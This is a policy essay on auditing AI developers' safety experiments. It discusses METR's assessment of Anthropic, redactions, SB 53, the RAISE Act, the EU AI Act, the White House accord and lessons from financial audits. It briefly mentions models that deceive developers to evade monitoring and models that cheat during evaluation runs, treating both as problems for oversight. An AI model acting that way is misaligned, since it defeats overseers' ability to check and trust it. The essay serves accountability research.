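Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably require people with such ties to step aside. Gyges also sees financial ties. METR accepts free tokens, which are the main product that AI companies sell. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money for that programme came from Coefficient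 Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof.

The social ties are a fair concern, and METR's disclosure only partly answers it, because readers know that the ties exist but not how much they matter. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which seems like a good idea. The funding is less worrying. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it would probably survive losing a $10 million grant. The tokens are a small problem if METR uses them only for research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent most of the tokens Anthropic provided for the autumn assessment on analysing data.

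Access probably creates a stronger dependence than money does, because METR can replace a donor but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of that standard much better than the operational part, because its team now uses Anthropic's offices and equipment and needs Anthropic's continued goodwill.

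Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is far too few to supervise a whole company, but it is enough to check one safety experiment thoroughly, since a few people can read every manual override and a random sample of transcripts in a few weeks. Anthropic has also begun to work with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of evaluation. More staff will help, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it commercial interests that METR doesn't have.

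Gyges's most convincing point is that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, although the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations. A developer could hide a problem by declining a single request. An auditor without legal powers can at least publish what it requested and what the developer refused, in general terms if necessary. An unexplained refusal to provide the run list would then count against the developer's claim.

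Brundage and colleagues propose that all auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to check auditors' work. They call for alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits, which creates a conflict of interest. But an auditor that refuses payment from the company it audits has to rely on donors, who have interests of their own. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

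### The developers' reasons for limits

Developers' main reasons to limit access are to protect dangerous information and their models from attackers, keep trade secrets from competitors, and protect users' privacy.

The security concern is legitimate, because attackers could steal a developer's secrets from any auditor that holds them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A developer can reduce the risk by having auditors work at its offices on its machines, as Anthropic now does, or by showing the most sensitive files only to a few members of the audit team. Both measures still allow the auditor to see what is necessary.

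Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what an auditor publishes than what it sees. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Anthropic applied this distinction when it gave METR a great deal of private data and then redacted the assessment, saying that the removed details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, that is a safety reason to redact, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

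After the chair of the British House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, the company refused to give the committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

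A second auditor could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it supports METR's conclusion. Competitors would learn nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that full reports go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR could also state whether a redacted item raised or lowered its estimate, though for some items even that might reveal too much.

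Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about that risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and the field can't develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, about six weeks before METR published the redacted assessment. The objection applies less to a single experiment, because an auditor can privately check a claim such as "the model gave harmful answers to 12 of 400 prompts" and report the result in one sentence. An auditor can't do this for "the risk is low", and for claims like that a private audit is a poor substitute for published evidence.

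Privacy matters most in A/B tests and impact experiments, which may involve the conversations of millions of people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Most checks don't require reading the conversations. An auditor can count the people in each group from coded identifiers, or send an analysis program to the developer and receive only the totals. Checking whether the developer classified conversations correctly is harder, because somebody has to read a sample. The developer can remove names first, as long as the auditor chooses the sample.

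Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. This could work well for a narrow question, such as how many conversations mention self-harm. But if the developer's own model writes the summary, following the developer's instructions, the auditor is again reading what the developer selected. As with any AI reviewer, the auditor should at least write the instructions and plant some known cases to check whether the model reports them correctly.

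## What laws and public commitments require

METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's goodwill, and a law could give auditors a firmer footing. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules for developers of the most powerful models. Five questions help to show how far an outsider could use such rules to check a safety experiment:

- Must the developer publish its test methods?
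- Must it keep the underlying records?
- Must it disclose unfavourable or abandoned experiments?
- May an outsider inspect?
- Is a false or misleading statement punishable?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

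New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the law closer to California's. The amended text repeats part of California's statement of intent almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so California's law is a reasonable first guide to New York's. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028.

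The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties are for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta declined to sign.

The table compares the California and EU rules with the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026:

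| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test methods? | Only summaries of risk assessments and their results | Details go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get a summary | No |
| Keep the records? | Only what the developer redacts from published documents, for five years | Yes, documentation of tests and results, for ten years under the code | No |
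| Disclose unfavourable or abandoned tests? | Results of assessments made under the developer's own framework, but no list of abandoned tests | Results go to the AI Office, but no list of abandoned tests | No |
| May an outsider inspect? | No | Yes, the European Commission can demand documents and test the model | Yes, an auditor the company hires |
| Are false statements punishable? | Yes, up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Yes, in answers to official requests, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

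### Publishing and keeping the evidence

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this summary in a system card. The law does not set a minimum level of detail, so a developer could leave out the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rule.

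SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but the developer must keep the redacted information for five years. This rule doesn't cover information that was never in those documents. For example, a developer that reports its model failed 30 of 400 jailbreak attempts and redacts the number must keep the number. If the developer never mentions the test, nothing in SB 53 stops it from deleting the transcripts the next day.

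The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The 2026 amendment repealed that version and replaced it with text modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement.

The EU asks developers to disclose more, but mostly to its AI Office rather than the public. Developers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluation methods and results and give the documentation to the office on request. Signatories of the code also send the office a report on each model, including random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant tests. An official could use the samples to check some of the scoring, but not to find tests that the developer left out.

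### Omissions and false statements

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize every catastrophic risk assessment they conduct under their frameworks, including those with bad results. But each developer writes its own framework, so it has a lot of control over which tests count as assessments. A developer that ran twenty jailbreak tests could treat nineteen as informal research and report only the one with the best result.

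The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements might apply to that lab. Publishing the best of twenty results as if it were the only one seems misleading, even if every word in the report is true. But a prosecutor would first have to learn about the other nineteen. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That would probably protect a developer whose logging software had silently discarded the longest conversations, provided its checks had been reasonable. The exemption is fair, because a company shouldn't be fined for an honest mistake made despite reasonable care, but it means a report can lack integrity even when the developer has not broken the law.

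Many safety experiments fall outside the ban. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. The ban would therefore not normally cover a misleading report about sycophancy. The rules on reporting incidents also exclude some experiments. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

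The penalties are also small. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones face the $1 million fine, and only the state's attorney general can sue. If a bad result would delay a release at a cost of $20 million, a company that cared only about money would risk a single $1 million fine even if it were certain to get caught. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's fines are much larger. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would outweigh the cost of the delay if the chance of getting caught were above about 3%. However, the EU's penalty for misleading information applies to what a company tells officials who ask, not directly to what it writes in a system card.

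SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to register every safety test and keep every transcript, the state could enforce that promise. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document for SB 53 instead of submitting its detailed safety policy. The thinner document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

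Strict promises can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed a threshold could force the company to slow down. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a binding threshold gives a developer more reason to want a particular result, which makes it more important that someone else can check the test.

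### Which audit clauses became law

Legislators have repeatedly proposed outside audits and then removed them. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside audit every year. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties but does not require them to use any. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final New York law also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts. Illinois kept its audit clause, and in July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster called the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

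The Illinois requirement could matter a great deal or very little, depending on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor doesn't need to open a transcript to check that a developer followed its own framework, but needs much more access to confirm reported results. Developers have until 2028 to prepare, and auditors won't be able to examine any records deleted before then.

Pozza and colleagues report that New York's law gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, which could perhaps use it to specify how much detail developers must disclose.

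The European Commission has the strongest powers of inspection. It can demand a developer's documentation and, if that is not enough to judge compliance, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. The EU's code of practice for these models also commits signatories to using independent evaluators, with exceptions, including for a developer that looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

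In California, employees partly substitute for inspectors. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the law protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, so an engineer who tells a private auditor such as METR about a missing test has no protection under this section of the law.

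The federal government has its own way of vetting models before release, but outsiders can't judge it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know its details.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

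The outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That could usefully include the software that records safety tests. But a company could keep the pledge without letting the auditor recompute any published results. The accord also does not commit companies to publishing the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee.

The accord has no legal force of its own. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Existing laws might still apply to a company that lied about complying with it. If a large developer falsely announced that an auditor had approved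 its controls on biological risk, California could treat the announcement as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that openly abandoned the pledge, however, would not have made a false statement.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord puts "so much faith in self-policing". The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

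In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

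### Experiments on users

SB 53 opens with findings that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that public trust would benefit from more information. The law does not require a company to disclose that research unless it concerns catastrophic risk. For example, an A/B test showing that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would not have to appear in a transparency report.

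Consumer groups have proposed rules on harms to chatbot users. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill, which has no legal force unless legislators adopt it. Every month, companies would have to assess their chatbots for risks of harm to users and publish information. The attorney general or another authority would choose the measures and decide what companies must publish, so a company could not switch to a more flattering measure after a bad month.

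Monthly figures alone don't show why reports of harm rise or fall, though. If 2% of users report a harmful conversation in May and 3% in June, the cause could be a model update, a change in who uses the product or a news story that prompted more complaints. A randomised comparison could tell these apart, but the section on assessments doesn't mention experiments or independent audits. The bill also sets a maximum time for keeping conversations, ten years with exceptions, but no minimum. The maximum protects users' privacy, but without a minimum, conversations may be deleted before an auditor can read them.

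The bill's liability rule may do more to encourage research. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a company may prefer not to study a harm, because the study could later prove that it knew about the harm. Under this bill, it would be liable either way, so it would gain less by staying ignorant. It might still worry that a published study would help users prove the chatbot had caused their injuries.

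Georgetown Law (2025), a brief by two former officials of the Federal Trade Commission and one of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, goes further on disclosure. It calls on companies to run controlled experiments comparing chatbots with short and long memories, to see whether memory makes them more sycophantic, and to publish the findings. It also calls for independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review. Its questions for companies include how many internal studies they have done on memory and unsafe behaviour, and what share of their safety evaluations they publish. With truthful answers, outsiders would know how many experiments were unpublished, but not what they found. The brief criticises OpenAI for publishing figures on users' mental health while warning that later figures might not be comparable, because the public could not tell whether harm was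 falling.

### What financial auditors can demand

Financial audits are subject to stronger rules. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor shredded documents. Auditors of public companies must now keep their working papers for seven years. It is illegal for a company's officers to mislead the auditor, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Public companies must also keep accounts that accurately reflect their transactions. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to log every safety test, whether or not it planned to report the result.

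A public board also inspects the auditors, checking the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. AI has no equivalent, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a giant loophole in the White House accord. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the worry is reasonable because a developer free to choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

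The first objection to copying this system is that annual audits need specialists, who are scarce, and compliance takes up the time of the developer's own researchers. Limiting the duty to companies with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53 does for most of its requirements, would spare small firms. Large firms can handle the work, since METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic needed only a few people and software can keep most of the records automatically.

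A more serious objection is that AI evaluators lack the agreed standards that accountants have. Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough, or how to score a run in which the model cheated. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may be better for not prescribing methods, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to companies writing the rules that others use to judge them. In American accounting, an independent non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

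Ball's argument is good against a law that sets a particular benchmark or threshold, which could be out of date within months. It is much weaker against record-keeping rules, because a duty to number every run, date every change and keep every transcript would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its thin compliance document would probably find that it had, because the company designed the document to be easy to follow. Financial audits have the same weakness, and Enron passed its audits. The answer is to choose checks that can reveal real problems. Comparing the run list with the published report is routine work, and it could expose a lab that ran twenty tests and reported one. An expert would still be needed to tell whether the test was too easy or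 the model poorly elicited.

Legislators could require developers to keep records before anyone agrees on how to judge the tests. If developers keep their transcripts now, an auditor in 2028 can apply new standards to old experiments.
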